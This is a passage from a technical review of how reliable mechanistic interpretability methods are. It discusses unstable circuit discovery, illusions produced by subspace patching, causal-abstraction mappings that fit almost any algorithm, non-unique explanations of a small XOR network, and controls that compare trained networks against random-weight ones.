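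Two circuits with slightly different edges need not lead to different filings, so Mahale wrote a fixed rule that turns each circuit into a short statement. In its main version, the statement names the part of the network that dominates the circuit (early, middle or late layers) and a size class (sparse, moderate or distributed). The flip rate is the probability that two specifications drawn at random give different statements. If N specifications produce statements, and n of them produce a particular one, then:

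flip rate = 1 − (sum of n(n − 1) over all statements) / (N(N − 1))

Suppose five analysts study a network. Three report "early layers, distributed" and two report "late layers, sparse". The flip rate is 1 − (3×2 + 2×1)/(5×4) = 0.6, meaning that 6 of the 10 possible pairs of analysts disagree.

In the real data the flip rate was 73.2%, against a preregistered threshold of 20%. The rule produced nine different statements, so the highest possible rate was about 89%. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of specifications, and "late layers, sparse" came from 28.5%. The median overlap between two circuits was 4%, equivalent to two 200-edge circuits sharing about 15 edges.

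Mahale then recomputed the flip rate using only pairs of specifications that agreed on one of the choices:

| Choice held fixed | Options | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Metric for evaluating the circuit | 4 | 59.4% |
| Kind of ablation | 7 | 70.1% |
| Objective used in the search | 6 | 70.2% |
| Threshold for circuit size | 3 | 70.7% |
| Source of corrupted inputs | 4 | 70.9% |
| Version of the prompts | 2 | 72.3% |
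| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

No single standard would fix the problem. Agreeing on a metric helps most and still leaves a majority of pairs in conflict.

However, the 73.2% figure depends heavily on circuit size. About a third of the surviving specifications selected circuits of only 10 edges, and 27% selected circuits of 10,000, out of 32,491 in the network. A 10-edge circuit can overlap with a 10,000-edge one by at most 0.1%, and such pairs make up 18% of all pairs. The statements also depend on circuit size. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 edges or more led to the same statement, which must have been "early layers, distributed", given the counts. The conflict between the two most common statements is therefore largely between very large circuits and very small ones.

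With size held fixed, the flip rate falls to 27.5%. Mahale also drew random circuits of the same sizes, and these flipped 42.3% of the time, so the search does better than chance. Both figures are averages, and the results vary greatly with circuit size. At every size from 10 to 200 edges, the discovered circuits were more stable than random ones. From 500 to 2,000 edges they were less stable, but only because a random circuit that large touches nearly every component and so almost always yields the same statement. For discovered circuits of up to 2,000 edges, the flip rate at each size was between 34% and 58%. This range is probably the fairest summary, since few people would call a circuit of 10,000 edges an explanation.

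The discards also skew the sample. Mahale discarded 52.3% of all specifications, but only 0.3% of those that used comprehensiveness, a metric based on the damage done by removing the circuit. For sufficiency, which is based on what the circuit can do alone, 77.9% were discarded. As a result, comprehensiveness accounts for 52% of the surviving specifications instead of the planned 25%. Shi and colleagues had already found that damage from removal is a poor guide to a circuit's quality.

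Statements still flipped often when the rule for writing them changed. The flip rate was 70% to 77% when the boundaries between size classes moved, 57.3% when size was dropped from the statement, and 39.5% under a cruder rule with only two possible statements. A bigger limitation is that a statement about early or late layers doesn't describe the algorithm, which is what Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to explain.

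This is one author's study of one model and one task. Every option came from a published implementation, but an expert might not defend every combination of them. The study shows that choosing freely among published settings can lead to conflicting accounts of where a behaviour is located, but not that careful analysts, who would throw out circuits that can't do the task, would disagree three times in four.

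### Could different circuits carry out the same computation?

If a network has redundant routes to an answer, two searches could keep different edges and still describe the same mechanism. Makou and colleagues tested this possibility, which is the most serious objection to treating low overlap between circuits as disagreement.

They used a copying task in which the input is a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated words and then A B C again, and the model should output D. They kept the task fixed and varied how common the words were in the model's training data, with four frequency bands and a mixed condition. Three fresh samples per condition in five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, gave 75 circuits. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 between two circuits from the same band and 0.366 between two from different bands, so the circuits differed almost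 as much when word frequency stayed the same as when it changed.

Next they took the edges that all five conditions shared, added the edges unique to one condition, and measured how much accuracy improved on each condition. The average gain on the other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on the condition the edges came from, depending on the model. Edges that did something special for, say, rare words should have helped little with common ones. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuit's performance. Swapping internal activations between frequency bands made no reliable difference.

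A method that cannot detect differences would give the same results, so they ran a positive control. They trained small networks on an artificial task with two rules, confirmed by ablation that the two rules relied on different components, and found that their tests detected the difference.

Makou and colleagues' circuits were not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, but circuits from more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. They attribute this asymmetry to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. In a smaller replication on subject-verb agreement, where the rare-word circuits were not systematically larger, the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. The circuits still had different edges but transferred broadly. Makou and colleagues also note that their test could miss an advantage of about one or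 two percentage points, and that they did not look for specialisation at particular text positions or in features inside a component.

Mahale tried to answer the objection by recording which sentences each circuit got right. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of sentences. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete, was 0.015. Mahale concluded that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

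That conclusion is too strong. The smallest circuits had an accuracy of 51%, about the same as guessing between the two names, and comparing circuits that can't do the task doesn't show whether working circuits share a mechanism. The largest had an accuracy of 95%. Two such circuits with unrelated errors would agree on 90.5% of sentences (0.95² + 0.05²) and still have a kappa of 0. The low kappa shows that the circuits make errors on different sentences, but both are right on most of them. Mahale's random seed selects the prompts, and the paper doesn't explain how circuits with different seeds were compared sentence by sentence.

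Makou and colleagues used a better test. It moves parts of one circuit into another, and nearly all of their circuits recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy. But they mainly used one search method, on tasks other than IOI, and the choice of method could matter a good deal. At matched sizes, in models above 160 million parameters, they found that a popular variant of EAP recovered only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC. Mahale relied on the EAP family, as did Méloux and colleagues, so some of the instability they report may come from those methods. Until someone runs the transfer test on IOI circuits of similar size that all do the task, the low overlap in Mahale's study will remain hard to interpret. Rival explanations can also describe different algorithms and still pass the usual tests, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) argues.

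### Changing the prompts

The mildest change is to draw a new sample of the same kind of sentence. Méloux and colleagues made 100 new datasets by bootstrapping (drawing prompts at random from the original dataset, with repeats allowed). The overlap between the resulting circuits averaged 0.561 across three models and three tasks, compared with 0.790 for newly generated datasets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts.

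Bootstrapping the data gave less stable circuits than paraphrasing the prompts. A likely reason is that a bootstrap sample leaves out about a third of the original prompts, so it behaves like a smaller dataset. The average for paraphrases also covers only two of the tasks. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean overlap under bootstrapping exceeds 0.8. The average circuit in their study fell well short of that, and circuits from the Llama models were less stable than those from GPT-2 small.

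Some of this variation comes from the network and some from the method. Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small and found that its standard deviation across prompts was about half its mean. With EAP, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. They distinguish this instability, which more data or better estimates could reduce, from non-identifiability, where no amount of data would single out one explanation.

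Better estimates do help make circuits more consistent between samples. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, modified a leading EAP variant that moves the input in small steps from corrupted to clean. The older method multiplies an activation's total change by the average gradient over all the steps, while theirs multiplies the gradient at each step by the activation's change in that step. Across four models, the new method's circuits overlapped between samples at least as much as the older method's, and often more, at similar faithfulness.

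Wu and colleagues also explain a finding that had made the IOI circuit look worse than it was. Miller and colleagues had measured faithfulness on single prompts and found that scores varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. Working with subject-verb agreement, Wu and colleagues traced the extreme scores to the denominator, which is the full model's effect. If that effect is 1.0 and the circuit misses it by 0.2, the relative error is 20%. If the effect is 0.01, the same miss gives an error of 2,000%. The most extreme scores therefore come mostly from prompts on which the model had hardly any preference between answers. This doesn't affect Miller and colleagues' other result, that a circuit's average score depends on the kind of ablation.

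**New wording** is a harder test. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and compared the circuits. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between the groups. They also found that circuits depended on the template in IOI and Greater-Than, and in Pythia-160M. They conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because the task can be phrased in unlimited ways.

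This seems to conflict with the overlap of 0.799 that Méloux and colleagues report for paraphrases, but the two studies measured different things. Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, which can hide differences between individual prompts, and they did not paraphrase the subject-verb task.

The objection about redundant routes also applies to Wu and colleagues, who rely mostly on overlap, because circuits with no edges in common might still do the same thing. They do describe one functional difference. When they used a circuit found on one sentence to push the model towards plural verbs on another, the model moved towards singular verbs instead. This one case shows that a circuit can fail to transfer between sentences, but not how often that happens.

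Makou and colleagues describe two other studies relevant to IOI. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found types of ordinary input on which the circuit fails systematically. Franco and colleagues (2026) traced a circuit for each prompt and found that the circuits cluster into families by template. A name mover head could keep its general role in every family while carrying quite different signals. The claim that this head copies names can therefore hold across templates even though a claim about which signals it uses may hold for only one.

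### Changing the network

An analyst can't compare circuits from different networks by counting shared edges, because the heads of one model have no fixed counterparts in another. The analyst has to compare roles or algorithms instead, and claims about those are easier to replicate because they are looser.

At that level the evidence is fairly encouraging. Makou and colleagues summarise work by Tigges and colleagues (2024), who tracked the IOI circuit and a circuit for continuing sequences through the training of Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The algorithm stayed stable while the components carrying it out changed. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) found consistent circuits for subject-verb agreement in English and Spanish, but only within a single model. Makou and colleagues note that both studies worked with whole heads or a single search per condition, and that neither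 tested whether the differences between circuits mattered.

Findings about instability need replication in other networks as much as findings about circuits do. Makou and colleagues saw the same broad transfer in all five of their models, though it was weakest in the smallest, which could barely do the copying task. Mahale preregistered a repeat of the IOI study on Pythia-160M and specified what would count as a failure to replicate, but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026.

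## Can a wrong explanation pass a causal test?

A wrong explanation can pass a causal test. Researchers turned to interventions in large part because a probe can detect information that the network never uses. In an intervention, they change an activation and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts, which is a test that a mere correlation might fail. Sometimes the intervention itself creates the predicted effect. In other cases the test works as intended, but several incompatible explanations pass it.

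### Patching along a direction

A feature is usually a direction in a component's activations, so researchers often patch only that direction and leave the rest of the component alone. Let v be a direction of length 1, and let a and b be the component's activations on inputs A and B. Patching from A into B gives:

patched activation = b + (v·a − v·b) v

The number v·a measures how strongly the direction is present in a. The patch sets that strength to its value on A and keeps everything at right angles to v as it was on B. If v carries the concept that distinguishes the two inputs, the network should behave as if the concept had the value it has in A.

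Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a network can behave this way even if it doesn't use v. Suppose a component's activation is a pair of numbers, h = (h1, h2). h1 is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but nothing later in the network uses it. h2 affects the output, but it is 0 on every input, so the network doesn't use this component to handle the concept.

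Suppose we now patch along the diagonal direction (1, 1), from a run with h = (1, 0) into a run with h = (−1, 0). Scaled to length 1, the direction is (0.71, 0.71), and its strength is 0.71 in the first run and −0.71 in the second. The difference is 1.41, so the patch adds 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (1, 1), and the new activation is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1). The output changes because h2 is now 1, a value it never takes on a real input. An analyst who looked only at the output would conclude that the diagonal direction carries the concept.

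Makelov and colleagues call a direction like h1 causally disconnected and one like h2 dormant. The diagonal correlates with the concept because of h1 and influences the output because of h2. Patching h1 alone doesn't change the output, because nothing downstream uses it, and neither does patching h2 alone, which replaces 0 with 0. Patching the whole component gives (1, 0), which also leaves the output unchanged. An analyst who ran these comparisons would notice that something was wrong.

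### The same effect in GPT-2

Real networks have many dimensions where this can happen. Each MLP in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 hidden activations and then compresses them to 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of those activations are disconnected from its output. Makelov and colleagues studied the layer 8 MLP during indirect object identification (IOI). It lies between the S-Inhibition Heads, which signal the position of the repeated name, and the Name Mover Heads, which use that signal. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this MLP.

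They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a direction that carries the position signal. DAS adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching it changes the output as intended. They then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names, so a successful patch should make the model give "John" a higher logit than "Mary". The names, objects and templates in the test sentences did not appear in DAS's training data. In the table, removing 100% of the logit difference means that the two names have equal logits on average, and removing more means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

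| What the researchers patched | Logit difference removed | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 MLP: all hidden activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| Layer 8 MLP: direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Layer 8 MLP: same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream after layer 8: everything | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8: direction found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
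| Residual stream after layer 8: same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP results match the two-number case. Patching the direction has an effect, but patching the whole MLP does not have that effect and instead slightly helps the right answer. Most of the direction's effect disappears when the disconnected part is removed.

The results were very different in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. There, the disconnected part is whatever the three Name Mover Heads cannot read, and removing it made little difference. Makelov and colleagues also calculated which direction would most shift these heads' attention from one name to the other. Its similarity to the direction found by DAS was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. So DAS found a faithful direction in the residual stream, although it had found a misleading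 one elsewhere. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, because earlier components can affect later ones at that position in the text only through it. They also recommend checking more than the result's effect on the output.

In the most informative experiment, the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers. They could still find a direction in its activations that changed the model's answers, and the effect was even stronger than before. The patch therefore works without relying on anything the MLP learned. The researchers expect to find such a direction in nearly any MLP that lies between two components that pass a feature from one to the other, whether or not the MLP contributes to the task.

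Makelov and colleagues saw the same pattern in a larger model, GPT-2 XL, when they looked for directions that would make it complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Earlier researchers had noticed that ROME, a method that overwrites a fact by changing the weights of one MLP, works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. This pattern helps to explain why. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35 a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention along one direction, and that this intervention loses almost all its effect without its disconnected part. An edit can therefore succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact.

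### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that a network's activations normally vary in directions that later parts ignore, so even a faithful direction can have a disconnected part. On their view, Makelov and colleagues found an ordinary fact about the geometry of activations.

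Wu and colleagues' main counterexample is a small network from the paper they criticise, by Makelov and colleagues. The network turns an input x into three hidden numbers, h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2 × h2 + h3, which equals x. Makelov and colleagues treat h3, the direction (0, 0, 1), as faithful because it carries x to the output. Wu and colleagues split this direction into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, patching h3 gives an output of 5, but patching along the connected part gives only 1.8. By the test used in the table above, even the faithful direction therefore looks like an illusion.

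This result depends on the length of the direction used in the patch. The patching formula requires a length of 1, but the connected part has a length of only 0.45. With the length corrected, the patch gives h = (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so the whole effect remains. Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues' code corrects the length, and state that this makes the apparent illusion larger. In this example, however, the correction removes the apparent illusion.

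Even with the corrected calculation, the test can't distinguish h3 in this network from the direction (1, 1, 0), which Makelov and colleagues call illusory. Because the network has a single output, the connected part of any direction that affects the output points along (0, 2, 1), so (1, 1, 0) passes the corrected test as easily as h3 does. Removing the disconnected part is a useful check, but it can't serve as the definition of an illusion.

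Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in this small network, because rotating the hidden layer's coordinates makes the "illusory" direction the one that carries the signal. In a real transformer, a rotation with the same effect would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream. They consider such a mixture a poor basis for an explanation because heads and MLPs seem to have different functions. Their argument therefore assumes that the components are meaningful units, which is reasonable, but the patching experiments don't establish it.

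The two groups also disagree about how to read the IOI results. Wu and colleagues think that flipping 4.2% of predictions amounts to finding nothing, since the model's accuracy on the task was 91.6%. When they repeated the search, they too got about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. They add that the logit measure can exaggerate an effect. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measure shows a reduction of about 50% even though the prediction doesn't change.

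That example starts from a near tie, however. In the IOI experiments the average logit difference is about 3.5, or odds of about 33 to 1 in favour of the right name. Removing 46.7% of that difference lowers the odds to between 6 and 7 to 1. The patch has a sizeable effect but rarely changes the answer, though Makelov and colleagues note that three such components together could. Still, an analyst who expected a successful patch to flip most answers would not have been misled by this direction.

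The factual experiments have a different weakness. Wu and colleagues object that the experiments fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on that same pair. A direction found this way may show only that the network can return whatever answer the other prompt had, and it probably wouldn't work on new facts. They recommend fitting a direction on many examples and testing it on others. This doesn't settle how often the problem would mislead a researcher who follows that advice and requires a high success rate.

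Another possible explanation of the MLP result is that the MLP contains two signals about name position that normally cancel out, and patching one direction might disturb the balance. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely because the effect also appears with random weights, and because nearly every MLP on the path would need its own pair of cancelling signals. They also argue that strong features seldom cancel almost exactly, but this argument is weaker because layers in several model families partly reverse each other's contributions.

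### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

A study may also claim that a whole algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that matching changes to the algorithm and the network have matching effects. A mapping assigns each of the algorithm's variables to its own part of the network's activations, and this determines which changes match.

Researchers usually test this with interchange interventions. They run a source input, take the value of one variable and insert it into a run on a different input, called the base. They do this in the algorithm and in the network, then compare the outputs. The score is:

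interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) = swaps after which the two outputs match / swaps tested

A simple algorithm for IOI might have one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. In "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the giver is John, who is named second, so the algorithm answers with the first name, "Mary". Replacing the variable's value with the one from a sentence where the giver is named first makes the algorithm answer "John". The swap counts as a match if the network also answers "John". If 70 of 100 swaps match, the IIA is 70%.

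How good an IIA score is depends on which swaps the researchers chose. If half of the swaps should leave the answer unchanged, a network whose answer never changes still scores 50%. In Makelov and colleagues' experiments, every swap should have changed the answer, so such a network would have scored 0%. Even an IIA of 100% shows only that the algorithm and the network agree on the swaps tested and under the mapping used.

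### Mappings that fit almost any algorithm

The choice of mapping turns out to be critical. DAS uses a linear mapping, which in effect rotates the space of activations and assigns some of the new coordinates to each variable. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if researchers allow any invertible mapping of each layer, then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof covers swaps of values that real inputs can produce, and it makes five assumptions:

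- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
- Every layer gives different activations to different inputs. The researchers proved that this is almost certain for an untrained transformer with exact arithmetic, and they cite evidence that it roughly holds in practice.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output. This can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce all their outputs.
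- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The first three assumptions suggest why the result holds. If a layer records which input the network received, a flexible enough mapping can compute the value that any variable of any algorithm would have on that input. After a swap, the mapping has to convert the altered value back into an activation, and it can produce one that leads to the required output. The mapping can therefore compute the algorithm itself, as long as the network keeps a distinct record of each input and has some activation that leads to each output.

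The theorem proves that a suitable mapping exists, but it doesn't show that anyone could find one by training. It also doesn't cover untrained networks, which don't solve the task. Sutter and colleagues tested both points experimentally.

They first trained a small network to take four lists of numbers, compare the first two with each other and the last two with each other, and decide whether both pairs match or neither does. They compared the network with two algorithms that compute one or both of these equalities as a separate step. With linear mappings, IIA was substantially lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which would normally suggest that the earlier layers hold the variables. With non-linear mappings, it was almost perfect in every layer, so the apparent location depended on the mapping. Even in an untrained network, the most complex mapping reached an IIA of over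 80%. For a third algorithm, which copies the first list and computes the answer from there in one step, IIA stayed at about 50% with every kind of mapping. The researchers think a suitable mapping exists but their mapping network was too small to find it.

They then tested the one-variable IOI algorithm on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Of the models they report on, only the two largest, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. With a non-linear mapping, the algorithm aligned perfectly with untrained models of every size. It also aligned, though less well, with the trained 31-million and 70-million models, which can't do the task. These scores come from test examples the mapping had not seen. The mapping had probably learned to work out the order of the names itself, from activations that still recorded the words.

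Linear mappings gave a more believable result. In the 410-million-parameter model, they came close to perfect alignment only at the end of training, and their IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. Simple non-linear mappings also improved during training, and eventually those with only one or two layers aligned perfectly. So we can learn something about the network from how complex a mapping must be to score well, even though we learn almost nothing from the score of a very complex mapping.

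The obvious restriction is to allow only linear mappings, and these experiments give it some support. But Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, which a linear mapping could miss. Linear mappings can also produce false alignments. The misleading direction in the GPT-2 MLP was linear, and the search found another after the MLP's weights had been randomised.

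Other restrictions come from an earlier debate about how powerful a probe should be. Researchers proposed measuring how easily a probe could memorise arbitrary labels, reporting its accuracy alongside its complexity, or preferring the probe that gives the shortest description of the data. One group has applied the memorisation check to causal abstraction. Sutter and colleagues say that the debate was never settled, and they offer no principled way to choose between a simple mapping with a lower score and a complex one with a higher score. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a general check that would have exposed the problem here, which is to run the same analysis on a network with random weights. A study that used only one mapping on one trained network can't show how much of its IIA comes from the mapping.

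### Listing every explanation of a tiny network

Both problems so far involve a search that finds something it shouldn't. But even when researchers check every candidate explanation and accept only perfect scores, more than one can pass, in which case the explanation is not identifiable.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* demonstrated this with neural networks small enough to search exhaustively. In the main example, the researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Each input was 0 or 1 plus a little random noise, and the network learned the task perfectly. They then looked for explanations in two ways.

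They first looked for circuits, keeping every subnetwork that computed XOR perfectly by itself, and found 85. They then looked for interpretations, which assign logic gates such as AND and OR to the neurons. To be consistent, an interpretation had to give the same result whether they translated the neurons' activations into 0s and 1s and then applied the gates, or let the network compute the next step and then translated. They counted 25 distinct explanations that were exactly consistent.

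They also started from algorithms, testing two ways to build XOR from simpler gates. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. The other checks separately for "only B is 1" and "only A is 1", then outputs 1 if either is true.

| A | B | At least one is 1 | Not both are 1 | Only B is 1 | Only A is 1 | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
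| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For each algorithm, the researchers tried every way of assigning its inner variables to sets of neurons. Both algorithms reached an IIA of 100%, with 159 assignments achieving this in total, so neither the algorithm nor its location was unique.

These two algorithms are different processes, because they respond differently to swaps. If the base input is A = 0, B = 1 and the source input is A = 1, B = 0, the first algorithm's inner values are the same on both inputs, so swapping one of them leaves the answer at 1. In the second algorithm, swapping in the source's value for "only B is 1" changes that inner value from 1 to 0. Both inner values are then 0, so the answer becomes 0.

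A network gives only one output after a given swap, so the two algorithms would contradict each other if these variables were mapped to the same neurons. Both can score 100% because their variables are mapped to different sets of neurons, and each algorithm is tested only by swaps on its own set. An analyst who started with either algorithm would have found perfect causal support for it and had no reason to look for the other.

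### Too little evidence or too many mechanisms

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis of the time found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper gives two reasons why several explanations can fit equally well. The first is underspecification, where the evidence is too weak to choose between them. For example, many probes can fit the same training data but give different results on new inputs. The second is overdetermination, where the network contains several mechanisms, each enough to produce the behaviour on its own, like the identical circuits C1 and C2 in the earlier example of an incomplete account.

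If the evidence is underspecified, at most one of the rival explanations may be true, whereas if the network is overdetermined, several may be true together, and an account that names just one of them is incomplete. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes reducing underspecification by restricting which explanations count, for instance by limiting a probe's complexity, and reducing overdetermination with more targeted interventions.

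It associates underspecification mainly with predictive methods, such as probes and SAEs, and overdetermination mainly with causal methods. The results of Sutter and colleagues don't fit this division neatly, because their method is causal but the perfect alignments with untrained models disappear when they restrict the mapping, as one would expect with underspecification. The two XOR algorithms could be a case of either, because a perfect IIA for each doesn't show whether the trained network relies on both.

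Non-identifiability is one of four ways an interpretability result can fail, according to the work. The last example in the table comes from the work itself, and the others come from this and earlier sections.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result varies with the sample, the random seed or the settings | Circuits found on resampled prompts overlap only partly |
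| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly | A researcher looks for a linear direction, but the network stores the information non-linearly |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two algorithms for XOR both reach an IIA of 100% |
| Mismatch between measure and claim | The researcher measures something other than what the claim is about | A probe can read a concept, and the researcher reports that the network computes it |

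Collecting more data reduces estimation error but does little for the other three. For example, a bigger sample of sentences would give a more precise estimate of how strongly the misleading direction in the GPT-2 MLP affects the output, but the direction would be just as misleading. That case is best described as a mismatch, because the patch measures how the network responds to an activation it would not normally produce, while the claim is about how the network works on ordinary sentences.

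### How serious is the lack of a unique explanation?

One reply is that explanations don't have to be unique. Philosophers of science have long accepted that several explanations of one thing can coexist if they answer different questions or simplify in different ways. That doesn't directly apply to the XOR result, because the researchers held the question and the kind of simplification fixed. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* also discusses a more practical version of the reply, that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict or control the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* supports this view.

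The practical version works for some purposes but not others. A researcher can use either XOR algorithm to predict what a particular swap will do, as long as the algorithm covers that swap. But removing a behaviour requires knowing about every mechanism that can produce it. In the example with C1 and C2, someone relying on a perfectly faithful account of C1 would disable C1 and leave the behaviour intact.

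The counts may also exaggerate the disagreement, because many of the candidates could be nearly equivalent. The XOR study counts two explanations as incompatible if they address the same behaviour in the same way but name different circuits or interpretations, so two circuits that differ by a single connection are incompatible. If a connection contributes nothing, a perfect circuit stays perfect with or without it, and both versions can be counted. The 85 perfect circuits are also a very small share of the about 262,000 subsets that the network's 18 connections allow. Makou and colleagues found that language-model circuits with different edges could often do the same job. But this objection doesn't apply to the two XOR algorithms, which predict different inner values.

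Further experiments might separate those two. A researcher could ablate the neurons assigned to one algorithm, then check whether the network still computes XOR and whether swaps on the other algorithm's neurons still have the predicted effects. If both checks pass whichever set is ablated, the network probably contains two mechanisms. If both fail when one set is ablated, but ablating the other set changes little, the first set's algorithm is better supported. If ablating either set breaks the network, each algorithm may be only partly right, like the two accounts in the dispute mentioned at the beginning.

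Such experiments are a reason not to treat non-uniqueness as permanent. The enumeration shows that an IIA of 100% doesn't guarantee a unique explanation, but it leaves open whether a stronger set of tests could. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* raises the possibility of using stricter criteria and requiring an explanation to satisfy several complementary ones. In a large model, however, researchers can't list all the candidate explanations, so they may not know which one their next experiment needs to rule out.

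A network with six hidden neurons is enough to show that the criteria don't guarantee a unique explanation, because that takes only one counterexample. But such a small network may be a poor guide to how common the problem is in language models. A larger network has more places to put each variable and more room for redundant mechanisms, which should increase the number of explanations that fit. However, a language model uses the same components for many tasks, and an explanation that had to hold across all of them could fail on any one. The results from GPT-2 and Pythia show that false alignments do occur in language models, at least when the location is poorly chosen or the mapping is very flexible. They don't show how many different explanations would remain if the search were limited to simple mappings and the results were tested on new examples and compared with an untrained network.

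## What do the methods report on networks whose answer is already known?

An interpretability method can report a mechanism that isn't there, or miss one that is. In an ordinary trained network, researchers can rarely tell when this has happened, because they don't know how the network works. They can test for these errors by running the method on a network they already understand.

A negative control is a network with no learned mechanism, so any that the method reports is a false positive. The perfect alignments that Sutter and colleagues found in untrained Pythia models are an example. A positive control is a network whose mechanism was planted or is fully known, and testing the method on it shows whether the method misses parts of the mechanism or picks out the wrong parts.

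### Finding sentiment in a random network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the salmon experiment on BERT, a language model. The researchers gave BERT random weights, ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. They checked whether the main patterns of variation in each layer correlated with whether the sentence was positive or negative. Some correlations were significant at the usual 5% level, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

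The correlations are easier to explain. If an analyst tests 1,000 unrelated patterns at the 5% level, about 50 will pass by chance. The researchers deliberately left out the standard correction for this and don't expect the correlations to survive it.

The probe probably succeeds because a random network still turns the same word into the same numbers every time. The network's activations therefore record which words a sentence contains, and words like "awful" predict sentiment. The probe has found real information, but BERT did not learn it. The probe doesn't measure whether the network has a concept of sentiment.

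### Measuring the gain over random networks

The remedy is to compare the trained network with many random ones. The researchers randomise the weights, repeat the entire analysis, and count how often a random network does at least as well as the real one:

p = (1 + random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + random networks tested)

Suppose a probe for sentiment has an accuracy of 0.82, where guessing would give 0.50. On 100 networks with random weights, the same probe has an average accuracy of 0.74 and never reaches 0.82. The original result is therefore 32 percentage points above chance but only 8 above the random-network average. The p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01, so random weights are an unlikely explanation for the full 0.82.

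Rejecting that explanation shows that training made sentiment easier to read, but the network may not use it for anything. The probe may also be reading something correlated with sentiment, such as the length of the review. With 100 random networks, the p-value can't go below 1/101, so it would be the same whether the best of them scored 0.81 or 0.75.

That lower limit can rule out a significant result when an analyst tests several layers. A common correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0042 for 12 layers. With 100 random networks, no layer could pass, however good its probe. The analyst would need at least 239 random networks. For a single test, 20 are enough, since 1/21 is just below 0.05.

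*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each:

- **Sentiment, in BERT.** Probes on every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but the test could not distinguish any layer from the random networks. The later layers did show a growing advantage.
- **Parts of speech, in BERT.** Only the middle layers did better than the random networks. Much of this information is already available from the individual words.
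- **The location of places, in Pythia-160M.** Here the researchers randomised the layers but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model first represents each token. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. After the random layers this fell to about 38%, while the trained layers improved slightly on the random ones.

For the last task, the trained model's final layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the average for the random networks. The figure is this large mostly because the random networks' scores varied so little. If their standard deviation were 0.4 percentage points, for example, 25 standard deviations would be a gain of 10 points. The figure shows that the improvement is real, but its size has to be reported separately.

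### Choosing a null model

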